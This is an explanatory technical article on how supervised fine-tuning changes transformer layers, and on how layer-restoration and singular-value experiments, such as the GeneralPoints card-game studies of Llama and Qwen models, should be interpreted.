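# Which transformer layers carry task-specific knowledge and which carry general capabilities after supervised fine-tuning, and how Llama and Qwen models differ

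## Layers, fine-tuning and what it means for a layer to carry knowledge

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a pre-trained language model further on example prompts with target answers. Developers use it to turn a model that only continues text into one that follows instructions, or to teach a model a narrow skill such as a card game. SFT usually changes weights in every layer, and a model that improves on the new task may lose abilities it had before. Researchers therefore ask which layers hold the new skill and which hold the older abilities. If the two are in different layers, a developer could train some layers and leave the rest unchanged.

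Much of the evidence comes from restoration, which means resetting chosen weights of a fine-tuned model to their values in an earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model) and testing what the model loses or regains. Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) did this with one of Meta's open Llama models and one of Alibaba's open Qwen models in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*. They concluded that the first and last layers strongly affect how well the Llama model performs when the rules change, while restoration had little effect on the Qwen model. Whether such a result shows that particular layers carry knowledge depends on what a layer does and what "carry" means.

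### The stack of layers

Llama and Qwen models are decoder-only transformers, networks that predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the tokens before it. Each token enters as a vector, a list of up to several thousand numbers. The vector then passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update and adds it to the vector. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, a term that *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) traces to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021).

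A layer makes its addition in two steps, which Nief, Reber and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Weight Grafting*, write as one formula. Split in two, with h for the running vector, it is

$$h' = h + \text{Attention}(\text{Norm}(h)), \qquad h_{\text{next}} = h' + \text{FeedForward}(\text{Norm}(h'))$$

where Norm rescales the vector. After the last layer, an output matrix turns the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary.

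Attention moves information between tokens using four weight matrices. The query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K produce vectors, and how well these match determines how much weight each earlier token gets. The value matrix W_V determines what those tokens contribute, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back into the residual stream. The feed-forward step works on each token separately. In the models that Jin and colleagues studied, it has three matrices. The up-projection widens the vector, the gate-projection controls how much of each widened component passes, and the down-projection returns the result to its original size.

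Each layer's update stays in the residual stream, so layer 3 can affect layer 20 directly. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes such effects as connections between non-adjacent layers. The layers are not independent, because changing layer 3's weights alters layer 20's input even if layer 20's own weights stay the same.

### What fine-tuning changes

SFT adjusts the weights, written together as θ, to make the target answers more probable. For a dataset D of prompts x with target answers y, training minimises the loss

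$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{(x,y)\in D} \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the model gives to answer y after prompt x. An example adds 0.69 to the loss when the model gives its target a probability of 0.5, and 0.11 at a probability of 0.9. Only the written target counts. If a puzzle has several right answers, the loss penalises a correct solution that happens to be missing from the data, as Jin and colleagues point out. Nothing in the formula refers to layers, either. Gradient descent spreads the correction over whatever weights are free to move.

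Full fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead freezes each original matrix W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA, and training adjusts only B and A. *Selective LoRA for Visual Tokens and Attention Heads* (2025) gives the sizes for a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion parameters, in which the running vector has 3,584 numbers and the value matrix produces 512. The value matrix therefore has 1,835,008 entries. With an inner dimension, or rank, of 8, A has 28,672 entries and B has 4,096, so LoRA trains one fifty-sixth as many entries as full fine-tuning would for this matrix.

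Evidence from LoRA may not carry over to full fine-tuning, since LoRA restricts the change in each matrix to a few directions. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments Reveal How Data, Layer, and Training Factors Shape*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models, some with LoRA and some with full fine-tuning, and mapped fine-tuned models according to the probabilities they gave to text. The LoRA models followed almost the same paths across the map as the fully tuned ones. This is some reason to think the evidence carries over, but it only shows similar behaviour, and two models can behave alike after changes in different layers.

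### Several things called general capability

In-distribution (ID) accuracy is accuracy on new examples that follow the rules of the fine-tuning data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy is accuracy on examples where the rules or the task differ. Jin and colleagues' main example is a card game in which the model must combine four cards into a formula that equals 24. The jack, queen and king all count as 10 during fine-tuning, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the OOD test. For the cards 1, 3, K and 6, (10 × 3) − (6 ÷ 1) is a correct answer under the training rule, and (6 × (13 − 1)) ÷ 3 is correct under the changed rule.

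Jin and colleagues use the term "OOD forgetting" for when out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy falls while in-distribution (ID) accuracy still rises. It differs from ordinary overfitting, in which a model gets worse on new examples of the task it is training on.

The changed card rule is a narrow test of general capability, and other measures may give different results. The same researchers also ran their models on unrelated benchmarks, and whether their Qwen model lost general capability depends on the benchmark. Between the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy and the end of SFT, it fell from 73 to 66 on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, but rose from 63 to 67 on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows explicit instructions.

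In other studies, "knowledge" means what a model learned in pre-training. Harada and colleagues include factual question sets such as NaturalQuestions and TruthfulQA in their evaluation. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) measures retained "pre-trained knowledge" by perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. On IFEval, LoRA training across all layers raised one model's perplexity from 14.53 to 14.70. A model's perplexity could stay steady even if the model forgot who wrote a given book, so a layer that looks important for perplexity may be unimportant for facts.

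### Strengths and directions in a weight matrix

A list of which entries changed in a large matrix is hard to interpret. The singular value decomposition (SVD) gives a more useful description. It rewrites any matrix as

$$W = U S V^{\top}$$

The columns of V are perpendicular input directions, and the columns of U are perpendicular output directions. Both are called singular vectors. S is a diagonal matrix of nonnegative strengths called singular values. When W is applied to a vector, it multiplies the part of the vector along each direction in V by the matching singular value and maps the result to the matching direction in U.

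Suppose that training changes a small matrix as follows:

$$W_{\text{old}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{new}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix} \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Both matrices have singular values 3 and 1. The old matrix triples vectors along (1, 0), and the new one triples vectors along (1, 1), so the singular vectors have turned by 45 degrees. The old matrix maps (1, 0) to (3, 0), while the new one maps it to (2, 1). This kind of change is a rotation. If the 3 on the old matrix's diagonal had changed to a 4 instead, only a singular value would have changed, and the singular vectors would have stayed the same.

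Singular value decomposition separates a matrix's directions (U and V) from their strengths (S), so an experimenter can combine U and V from one checkpoint with S from another to restore only the directions or only the strengths. A matrix's rank is the number of its singular values above zero, so a LoRA update with its rank set to 8 has at most eight such values.

### Four claims in one sentence

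"Layer 12 stores the task" can make at least four different claims.

- The weights of layer 12 changed most. Zhao and colleagues measure this by squaring the change in every entry of a layer's four attention matrices, adding up the squares and taking the root. For the two small matrices above the result is 2. Their measure leaves out the feed-forward matrices.
- Removing the change in layer 12 destroys the skill. The experimenter returns that layer to its pre-trained weights and leaves all others fine-tuned. If the skill disappears, the change was necessary.
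- Adding the change in layer 12 alone gives the skill. Here every other layer keeps its pre-trained weights. If the skill appears, the change is sufficient.
- The information is readable at layer 12. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that researchers train to predict the answer from the running vector at that depth. Another is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to the vector early.

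Removal and addition are two settings of one formula, which Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, call grafting:

$$\theta = \theta_{\text{pre}} + \gamma \odot (\theta_{\text{ft}} - \theta_{\text{pre}})$$

The mask γ is 1 for each weight that takes its fine-tuned value and 0 for each that keeps its pre-trained value. The symbol ⊙ denotes entry-by-entry multiplication. Setting γ to 0 for layer 12 and 1 elsewhere tests whether layer 12's fine-tuned changes are necessary, and swapping the zeros and ones tests whether those changes are sufficient.

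The four claims can conflict even in a simple toy model. The model has three layers and a running vector of two numbers, both starting at zero. Its answer, +1 or −1, is the sign of the first number, and the second number does not affect the output. Before fine-tuning, no layer adds anything. After fine-tuning, layers 1 and 2 each find the right answer in the prompt and add it to the first number, while layer 3 adds ten times the right answer to the second.

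| Layer | Size of change | Skill if this change alone is missing | Skill if this change alone is present | Answer readable after this layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | intact | present | yes |
| 2 | 1 | intact | present | yes |
| 3 | 10 | intact | absent | yes |

Layer 3 changed most but contributes nothing to the answer. Layers 1 and 2 are each sufficient but not necessary, because either one supplies the answer when the other does not. The last column is the least informative, because a probe after layer 3 would find the answer even if the experimenter restored layer 3 to its pre-trained state, since what layer 1 added is still in the residual stream.

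If the model instead answers only when the first number has a magnitude of at least 2, removing the fine-tuning change from either layer 1 or layer 2 destroys the skill, and neither change produces it alone. The fine-tuned weights of all three layers are the same as before.

### The same splits in real networks

A layer whose weights did not change in training cannot hold anything new, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its importance. In *Are All Layers Created Equal?*, Zhang, Bengio and Singer (2019) reset layers of trained networks to their values from before training. Some resets did no harm, and others reduced accuracy to chance. *The intriguing role of module criticality in the generalization of deep networks* (2019) found no difference between critical and non-critical parts of networks in their distance from the starting weights. Those networks were trained from scratch,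 but Li, Sen and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for fine-tuning in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*. In four Llama, Qwen2 and GPT-2 models, the layers whose attention patterns changed most were not reliably the ones that mattered most for the task.

The toy model's redundancy also occurs in practice. Nief and colleagues taught models invented facts about films, then used the fine-tuned weights at some tokens of a prompt and the pre-trained weights at the others. In some cases, the models could recall the fact with fine-tuned weights only at the actor's name, and in others with fine-tuned weights only at the last token before the answer. Accuracy was near zero when the fine-tuned weights were used everywhere except those two places. The experiment varied the weights by token position rather than by layer, but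 the same reasoning applies to layers.

Probes have repeatedly found information in models that the models do not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) provides an unusually clear example, because the task has a known solution. Probes could read depth, distance, and the bracket at the top of the stack (the latest one still open) from a model that processes nested brackets. Erasing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, but blocking attention to the top-of-stack bracket made performance collapse.

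The separation is less complete in a large language model. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026) examined a truthfulness probe in Google's Gemma-2-9B. Removing features that both the probe and the model relied on flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

Activations can also affect a model's answer when probes recover little from them. In vision transformers that count objects, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that replacing the activations of some middle-layer tokens changed the answer, although probes recovered little about the count from those tokens. In the final layers, probes recovered the count easily, but replacing activations no longer affected the answer. Interventions can show that a token matters, but not whether it holds the answer or only passes on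 an intermediate signal.

*Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) tested whether probes could read "parent" concepts in a model, and whether editing the directions that encoded those concepts changed the model's word predictions. Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B did fairly well on both tests, while Qwen3 14B often did reasonably well on the first and poorly on the second. Probes alone would not have shown this difference. It may be due to size rather than model family, since Qwen3 14B is the largest of the three.

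### Naming the layers

Papers don't always use "top" and "bottom" for the same ends of the model. Jin and colleagues describe restoring "every top-k layer" for k = 5, 10, 15 and so on, and then report results for the "first 30 layers", so their top layers are the ones nearest the input. They also use "top-k singular vectors" for those with the largest singular values, which has nothing to do with depth. Zhao and colleagues divide the layers into five segments and write 10000 for training only the segment nearest the input. They call this the "bottom segment" in the main text but list it under "Top-layer Segments" in the appendix.

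Layer numbers here count from the input. Early layers are nearest the input, late layers are nearest the output, and middle layers lie between. A block is a group of adjacent layers that an experiment treats as one unit. The same layer number can fall at different relative depths in different models. Layer 12 is halfway through the smallest Qwen2.5 model, which has 24 layers (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024), but a quarter of the way through the 14-billion-parameter version, which has 48 (*Qwen2.5-1M Technical Report*, 2025). Harada and colleagues avoid this problem by stating depth as a fraction, from 0 at the input to 1 at the output.

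## How a restoration experiment works

In a restoration experiment, the experimenter resets some layers of a fine-tuned model to their weights from an earlier checkpoint of the same model, called the reference checkpoint. They measure the resulting model's ID and OOD accuracy without further training, then start again from the fine-tuned model with a different set of layers.

The hybrid's weights follow the grafting formula, with the reference checkpoint in place of the pre-trained model and a mask that is 0 throughout the restored layers and 1 everywhere else. If A stands for accuracy, the share of the gap that a hybrid recovers is

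$$\text{recovered share} = \frac{A_{\text{hybrid}} - A_{\text{ft}}}{A_{\text{ref}} - A_{\text{ft}}}$$

If the fine-tuned model has an OOD accuracy of 9% and the reference has 17%, a hybrid that scores 15% has recovered three quarters of the gap. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses a similar measure in the opposite direction. It moves single fine-tuned components into the base model and computes how much of the gap between the two models each one closes.

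If OOD accuracy rises and ID accuracy holds steady, the fine-tuned weights in the restored layers were hurting performance under the changed rules, and the new skill doesn't depend on them. If ID accuracy falls and OOD accuracy doesn't rise, restoring the layers may simply have damaged the model.

Small differences in accuracy are weak evidence when the test is small. Jin and colleagues evaluate on 234 problems, so each problem accounts for 0.43 percentage points. At an accuracy of 15%, the standard error is about 2.3 points. Two hybrids can be compared more precisely by running them on the same problems and counting how many answers change from right to wrong and how many from wrong to right, provided that most answers stay the same.

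### Restoring only strengths or only directions

Jin and colleagues restore only the singular values of a matrix in one test and only its singular vectors in another:

$$W_{\text{values}} = U_{\text{ft}}\, S_{\text{ref}}\, V_{\text{ft}}^{\top}, \qquad W_{\text{vectors}} = U_{\text{ref}}\, S_{\text{ft}}\, V_{\text{ref}}^{\top}$$

Suppose that fine-tuning has turned the singular vectors of a small matrix by 45 degrees and raised its larger singular value from 3 to 4:

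$$W_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{ft}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.5 & 1.5 \\ 1.5 & 2.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The two partial restorations give

$$W_{\text{values}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{vectors}} = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The fine-tuned matrix is 2.65 from the reference, measured as before by the root of the summed squared differences. Restoring the values reduces the distance to 2, and restoring the vectors reduces it to 1.

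Let d be the size of the change in the singular values, which is 1 in this example. Multiplying by U and V doesn't change lengths, so restoring the values moves the fine-tuned matrix by exactly d, and restoring the vectors leaves it exactly d away from the reference. If d is small compared with the whole update, restoring the values barely changes the matrix, while restoring the vectors undoes almost all of the update.

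### Why singular values record so little of an update

In a large matrix, d is usually small, for a reason that comes down to counting. Write the update as ΔW = W_ft − W_ref and express it in the reference matrix's own directions:

$$C = U^{\top} \Delta W\, V, \qquad c_{ij} = u_i^{\top} \Delta W\, v_j$$

For an n×n matrix, C has n² entries, and their squares add up to the same total as the squared entries of ΔW. Nothing has been lost, only re-described. *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* (2026) differentiates the decomposition W = USVᵀ, which for a small update gives

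$$C \approx \Omega_U S + \Delta S - S\, \Omega_V$$

Here Ω_U and Ω_V describe the small rotations of the two sets of singular vectors. The matrix of a small rotation is antisymmetric: its entry in row j, column i is minus the entry in row i, column j. Its diagonal must therefore be zero, and multiplying by the diagonal matrix S keeps it zero. On the diagonal of C only ΔS remains, so

$$\Delta \sigma_i \approx u_i^{\top} \Delta W\, v_i$$

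*Derivative of the truncated singular value and eigen decomposition* (2025) has the same result in a form that also covers complex matrices.

The other n² − n entries of C don't affect the singular values to first order. They turn the singular vectors. For each pair i and j, two entries of C determine two rotations, one of which is

$$(\Omega_U)_{ij} = \frac{\sigma_j c_{ij} + \sigma_i c_{ji}}{\sigma_j^2 - \sigma_i^2}$$

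*Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?* proves that rotations alone can produce every off-diagonal entry as long as the singular values are positive and all different. The n singular values and the n(n − 1)/2 rotations for each of U and V add up to n², the number of entries in an n × n matrix.

If an update has no special alignment with the matrix, its squared size is spread evenly over these coordinates on average, and the singular values account for 1/n of it. Rectangular matrices behave similarly. The Qwen2.5 value matrix described earlier has 512 singular values, one for every 3,584 entries. For an unaligned update of that matrix, restoring the singular values would leave about 99.99% of the distance to the reference, while restoring all the singular vectors would leave about 1.7%.

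Such an update changes each singular value by about as much as it changes a typical entry. Jin and colleagues found that singular values in the attention matrices they plotted shifted by no more than 0.005, which they treat as noise. But we can conclude little more from this than that individual entries hardly changed, and thousands of small changes to entries can add up to a large change in the matrix.

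Jin and colleagues also found that restoring singular vectors affected accuracy much more than restoring singular values, and concluded that rotation is more important. But according to the counting argument, almost any unaligned update, even a random one, would produce this contrast, so it is weak evidence that SFT works through rotation in particular.

By the same argument, restoring all the singular vectors in a set of matrices is close to restoring the matrices themselves. This makes the paper's layer-by-layer results easier to interpret. Its method section describes resetting the "full parameters" of each group of layers, while its results section describes resetting singular vectors, but the difference hardly matters for unaligned updates.

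### Where this reasoning stops

Real updates may be aligned with the existing weights. If fine-tuning multiplied a matrix by 1.1, its singular values would all grow by 10% and its singular vectors would stay the same. Restoring the original singular values would then undo the whole update, and restoring the vectors would have no effect. Gradients depend on the training data and the current weights, so they may not behave like random matrices. An experimenter can check by computing d and the size of ΔW for each matrix. Even a small leftover difference in the weights could affect the model's behaviour if it lies along a direction in which the model's inputs are large.

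Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, an earlier study of the same card game, offer a reason why training might prefer rotation. Take two matrices that a model applies one after the other. Rotating the output of the first by R and undoing the rotation in the second leaves the product unchanged:

$$(W_2 R^{-1})(R\, W_1) = W_2 W_1$$

The singular vectors rotate while the singular values stay the same. For a training step of size η, the paper gives the squared change in the weights as order η² for such a rotation and order η for a direct change in the singular values. The second figure looks wrong, because a singular value that changes by order η also contributes order η² once squared, so this comparison gives rotation no advantage. Also, a pair of rotations that leaves the model's function unchanged can't explain why its accuracy fell.

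The argument also fails when an experimenter restores only some of the singular vectors. Jin and colleagues restore the vectors for the largest 64 singular values, then the largest 256, 512 and so on up to the full set. The resulting matrix has some directions from one checkpoint and the rest from another, and the two groups need not be perpendicular, so a direction may appear twice or not at all.

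This can do great damage even after a tiny update. Suppose the reference matrix has 1.01 and 1 on its diagonal, and fine-tuning swaps them:

$$W_{\text{ref}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{ft}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1.01 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{top vector restored}} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.01 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The direction (1, 0) is the strongest in the reference matrix but the weaker of the two in the fine-tuned matrix. Restoring only the top vector therefore uses (1, 0) twice and erases (0, 1), although the reference and fine-tuned matrices are almost identical.

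Large matrices can have many singular values close together, and Jin and colleagues point out that a single training step can swap the order of two of them. The rotation formula above divides by the difference between squared singular values, so when that difference is small, a slight update turns the singular vectors by a large angle. *Correction of Errors in the First-Order Perturbation Expansions of Singular Vectors* (Okša, 2007) derives the same kind of denominator while correcting an earlier published version. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries turns the singular vectors of the reference matrix above by about 32 degrees, but those of the matrix with 3 and 1 on its diagonal by only 0.3 degrees.

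*Perturbation expansions and error bounds for the truncated singular value decomposition* (2020) explains that if two singular values are exactly equal, their individual vectors aren't unique, although the subspace they span together is. If a cut-off separates these vectors, the result depends partly on which ones the software returned. Restoring all the vectors avoids this problem, so the layer-by-layer results are more reliable than those for the top singular vectors.

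### Prefixes, blocks and single layers

The experimenter also has to decide which layers to restore together. Prefix restoration starts at the input and adds more layers at each step. Jin and colleagues restore the first 5 layers, then the first 10, and so on up to the whole stack. Block restoration restores one run of neighbouring layers and leaves the others fine-tuned. Single-layer restoration restores one layer at a time and leaves the others fine-tuned.

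Prefix results are easy to misread. For example, a four-block model might have an OOD accuracy of 9% after fine-tuning, and 15%, 14%, 12% and 17% after an experimenter restores the first one, two, three and four blocks. The experimenter measured the 5-point gain from restoring block 4 only with blocks 1 to 3 already restored, so the gain doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning damaged general ability in block 4.

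Two different models could produce this curve. In the first, restoring blocks 1 to 4 changes accuracy by +6, −1, −2 and +5 points respectively, regardless of which other blocks have been restored. In the second, restoring block 1 adds 8 points and no other block has an effect of its own, but fine-tuning has adapted block 4 to the blocks before it. Accuracy therefore drops by 2 points when blocks 1 and 4 come from different checkpoints, by 1 when blocks 2 and 4 do, and by 2 when blocks 3 and 4 do.

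| Blocks restored | OOD accuracy if effects add up | OOD accuracy if mismatch has a cost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 9 |
| 1 | 15 | 15 |
| 1 and 2 | 14 | 14 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 12 | 12 |
| All four | 17 | 17 |
| Only 2 | 8 | 8 |
| Only 3 | 7 | 7 |
| Only 4 | 14 | 4 |

The two models have identical prefix curves, but restoring block 4 alone raises the first model's score by 5 points and lowers the second's by 5. The second model's late gain comes only from ending the mismatch between restored and unrestored blocks.

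The end of a prefix curve is also fixed in advance. Once every layer is back in its earlier state, the hybrid is identical to the reference model, provided that the embedding and output matrices match too, so it must get the same score. If accuracy drops below the reference's score along the way, a later step must raise it again. This matters for the Llama result about the last layers, which comes from a prefix sweep.

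The last step shows only that fine-tuned block 4 does harm when the other blocks are restored. The hybrid at that point is the reference model with a fine-tuned block 4, and it scores 5 points less than the reference. *Reversion, Retention, and Semantic Intervention* (2026), a study of fine-tuned CLIP models, which match images with text, tests each component both ways, by reverting only that component and by keeping only that component fine-tuned. It also notes that later computation stays active after an edit and can compensate for it. A component may therefore look unimportant when only that component is reverted.

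Another check that takes only a few runs is to restore the blocks cumulatively, starting from the output end. Restoring block 4, then 3 and 4, then 2 to 4, and finally all four would give 14, 12, 11 and 17 in the additive model, but 4, 6, 7 and 17 in the other. An experimenter could run all 16 combinations of four blocks, but 32 separate layers have more than four billion combinations.

Restoring fewer layers at a time locates an effect more precisely but makes it harder to detect. If each of five layers contributes one point, restoring them together changes accuracy by five points, or about 12 of 234 problems. Restoring only one changes two or three problems, which is well within the noise. Single-layer tests also miss redundancy, as in the earlier toy model, where either of two layers could supply the answer. Restoring a whole block can detect redundancy between layers in that block, but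 not redundancy between blocks.

### The choice of reference checkpoint

What the experiment tests depends on which earlier weights the layers are restored to. Restoring them to their pre-trained weights undoes every change SFT made to those layers, useful or harmful, while restoring them to a checkpoint from the middle of SFT undoes only the changes made after it.

Jin, Lv and colleagues used the pre-trained model's singular vectors. In the later study, Jin and colleagues used those of the checkpoint with the best OOD accuracy, which was number 140 of 1,100 for Llama and number 120 of 800 for Qwen. This suits a study of OOD forgetting, which they define as happening after that peak. It also avoids confusing format errors with a loss of arithmetic ability. Early in SFT, the model is still learning how to write its answers. At checkpoint 10 of the Llama run, 80% of its attempts had an invalid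 format and OOD accuracy was zero. If the pre-trained model is the reference, restoring enough layers may bring the format errors back, which would lower OOD accuracy even if the arithmetic were intact.

When the reference is a mid-training checkpoint, here checkpoint 140, restoring a layer can't remove what the model learned before that checkpoint, because both versions of the layer contain it. A layer that changed mostly before then will look irrelevant to the new task, although restoring it to its pre-trained weights might show that it is essential.

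Picking the checkpoint with the highest score also selects partly for luck. The scores around Llama's peak correspond to 37 correct answers out of 234 at checkpoint 130, 41 at checkpoint 140 and 35 at checkpoint 150. Differences this small could be chance, and a reference chosen for its high score will tend to do a little worse on new problems. Choosing the reference on one set of problems and testing the hybrids on another would remove this bias.

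### Mismatched neighbours and controls

Training adjusts all the layers together, so a hybrid combines weights in a way that no training run produced. A restored layer takes input from the fine-tuned layers before it and passes its output to the fine-tuned layers after it. This mismatch can lower accuracy even if the restored layer held no knowledge of its own.

The pair of rotations described earlier gives an extreme example. Suppose fine-tuning had changed W₁ to RW₁ and W₂ to W₂R⁻¹, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Restoring W₁ alone gives W₂R⁻¹W₁. If R is a half turn in the plane, the output now has the wrong sign, so the restoration has broken a function that fine-tuning left intact. This could happen inside a single layer, because an attention head applies its value matrix and then its output matrix. The matrices that Jin and colleagues list for their singular-vector analysis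 include W_V but not W_O.

*Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a useful set of controls for separating some of these explanations. The researchers study how well models revise a text when a checker reports exactly what is still wrong, such as a word count that is too high. In part of the work, they restore pre-trained weights in instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. They copy every weight in the chosen layers, including the normalisation weights, and treat the final normalisation and output matrix as a separate unit.

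Their sham condition goes through the same procedure but keeps the fine-tuned weights. If a sham model behaves differently from the fine-tuned model, the procedure itself is the cause, for instance through rounding when the software saves the weights. An experiment on singular vectors needs a slightly different sham, which decomposes the fine-tuned matrix, multiplies its own three parts back together, and saves the result. Restoring only the singular values is nearly the same as this sham when fine-tuning has hardly changed those values. The small effect that Jin and colleagues found is therefore some evidence that their procedure does not itself change the model's behavior much.

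A partial dose mixes the two sets of weights. Jiang and colleagues use an equal mixture:

$$\theta_{\text{half}} = 0.5\, \theta_{\text{ft}} + 0.5\, \theta_{\text{ref}}$$

Half restoration moves every weight in the chosen layers halfway back to its value before fine-tuning, which is different from fully restoring half of the layers. An effect that grows with the amount of restoration is harder to attribute to chance, but it could still come from a mismatch between the restored layers and their neighbours, which can also grow as the weights move further.

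The third control restores a set of scattered layers with the same number of parameters as the block under test. If restoring layers 9 to 16 lowers a model's performance, the cause may be their location or simply the number of layers changed. Restoring eight scattered layers helps to separate these explanations, but the comparison is imperfect. A block of eight neighbouring layers has at most two boundaries with fine-tuned layers, while eight scattered layers can have up to sixteen, so mismatch may do more damage in the scattered set. If the block still does more damage, that is good evidence that its location matters. If the scattered set does as much damage or more, the result is hard to interpret. Fine-tuning may also have changed one set of layers much more than the other, even if their parameter counts are equal. Matching the size of the weight change would be a stricter test.

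Jiang and colleagues also guard against selecting layers that scored well only by chance. They screen several groups of layers on one set of cases, then retest the selected groups on cases not used for the selection. For Llama, the second set has 360 cases.

Measuring more than one kind of failure also helps. In Gemma, restoring one group of middle-to-late layers made the model much less likely to edit in the right direction, while restoring the last eleven layers made it more likely to end up further from the target length. These different failures suggest that the two groups have different functions, which a single accuracy score would not have shown. However, Jiang and colleagues caution that replacing so many weights disrupts the model broadly, which limits what the results can show about what particular layers do.

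## Restoring layers in a card-game experiment

The claim that Llama's first and last layers govern OOD accuracy comes from two papers about the same card game. Jin, Lv and colleagues published the first in August 2025, and Jin and colleagues published the second in September and later revised it. The papers use different reference checkpoints for restoring layers, and several of their conclusions about layers differ.

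### The game

In the card game GeneralPoints, the prompt lists four cards as text, and the model must use each exactly once to make 24. For 5, 4, 10 and 7, one answer is (7 − 5) × 10 + 4. This hand has no face cards, so the answer is right under both the training rule, which counts J, Q and K as 10, and the out-of-distribution (OOD) rule, which counts them as 11, 12 and 13. For K, J, 1 and 1, the OOD rule allows (13 + 11) × 1 × 1 = 24, but a model that still counts K and J as 10 cannot reach 24.

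The model first writes down the cards, then the number each card stands for, and then the formula. It gets up to six attempts at each hand, with feedback from a program that checks its answers. A hand counts as solved if any attempt succeeds, so accuracy on a single attempt would be lower than the scores below.

The game comes from a 2025 study by Tianzhe Chu and colleagues, who concluded that "SFT memorizes, RL generalizes". In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, and training makes the rewarded answers more probable. Jin and colleagues point out that this conclusion is based on RL runs that began at one checkpoint, the end of SFT. Jin's team tested the model at many checkpoints during SFT.

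### The rise and fall of OOD accuracy

Jin and colleagues used full fine-tuning to train Llama-3.2-11B-Vision on 100,000 examples and Qwen-2.5-7B on 80,000. The Llama model's out-of-distribution accuracy rose quickly and later fell by about half.

| Llama checkpoint | OOD accuracy | Hands solved, of 234 | Attempts with invalid format | Attempts with wrong numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 0 | 80.06% | 0.78% |
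| 30 | 10.26% | 24 | 0.99% | 20.59% |
| 50 | 12.39% | 29 | 0.08% | 4.30% |
| 100 | 17.09% | 40 | 0% | 4.74% |
| 140 | 17.52% | 41 | 0% | 3.82% |
| 1,100 | 8.97% | 21 | not given | not given |

Format errors had almost gone by checkpoint 50, so Jin and colleagues attribute the gain from there to checkpoint 140 mainly to better arithmetic. ID accuracy kept rising after the OOD peak. By their rough figures, it was about 40% at checkpoint 420 and 80% at checkpoint 1,200. (They trained past checkpoint 1,100 but treat it as the end of SFT.)

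After checkpoint 140, the model may have stopped following the new rule and gone back to reading a king as 10. Or it may have become worse at sums with 11, 12 and 13, which it doesn't practise as card values during fine-tuning. It probably didn't lose arithmetic ability in general, because it was solving more and more hands under the training rule.

Jin and colleagues lean towards the first explanation for an earlier stage of training. Between checkpoints 50 and 140, the loss on OOD answers rose even though OOD accuracy also rose. They say the model wrote the wrong number for face cards more often, but was better at finding a formula when it got the numbers right. Their error counts don't clearly support this, since attempts with wrong numbers went from 4.30% to 3.82% over the same period. The counts also stop at checkpoint 150, before most of the fall.

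If the model went back to reading kings as 10, the "OOD capabilities" that Jin and colleagues assign to certain layers are the ability to follow a changed instruction, which is much narrower than mathematical reasoning.

Jin and colleagues found the same rise and fall in two other tasks. In a navigation task, the model learns to give absolute directions such as north, and the OOD test requires relative ones such as left. In a matrix task, it learns to compute the rank, and the OOD test requires the determinant. Qwen's peak came late in both, at checkpoint 95 of 100 in navigation and 650 of 800 in the matrix task. The published layer results cover only the card game.

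### Is the fall larger than chance?

The paper lists a test size of 234 for all three tasks, and every accuracy in its error table corresponds to a whole number of hands out of 234. The Llama model therefore went from 41 solved hands to 21. The table's caption mentions 24 problems, but 17.52% of 24 is not a whole number.

If we treat the two results as independent samples, the pooled accuracy is 62 out of 468, or 13.25%, and the fall in standard errors is

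$$z = \frac{0.1752 - 0.0897}{\sqrt{2 \times 0.1325 \times 0.8675 / 234}} \approx \frac{0.0855}{0.0313} \approx 2.7$$

A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time.

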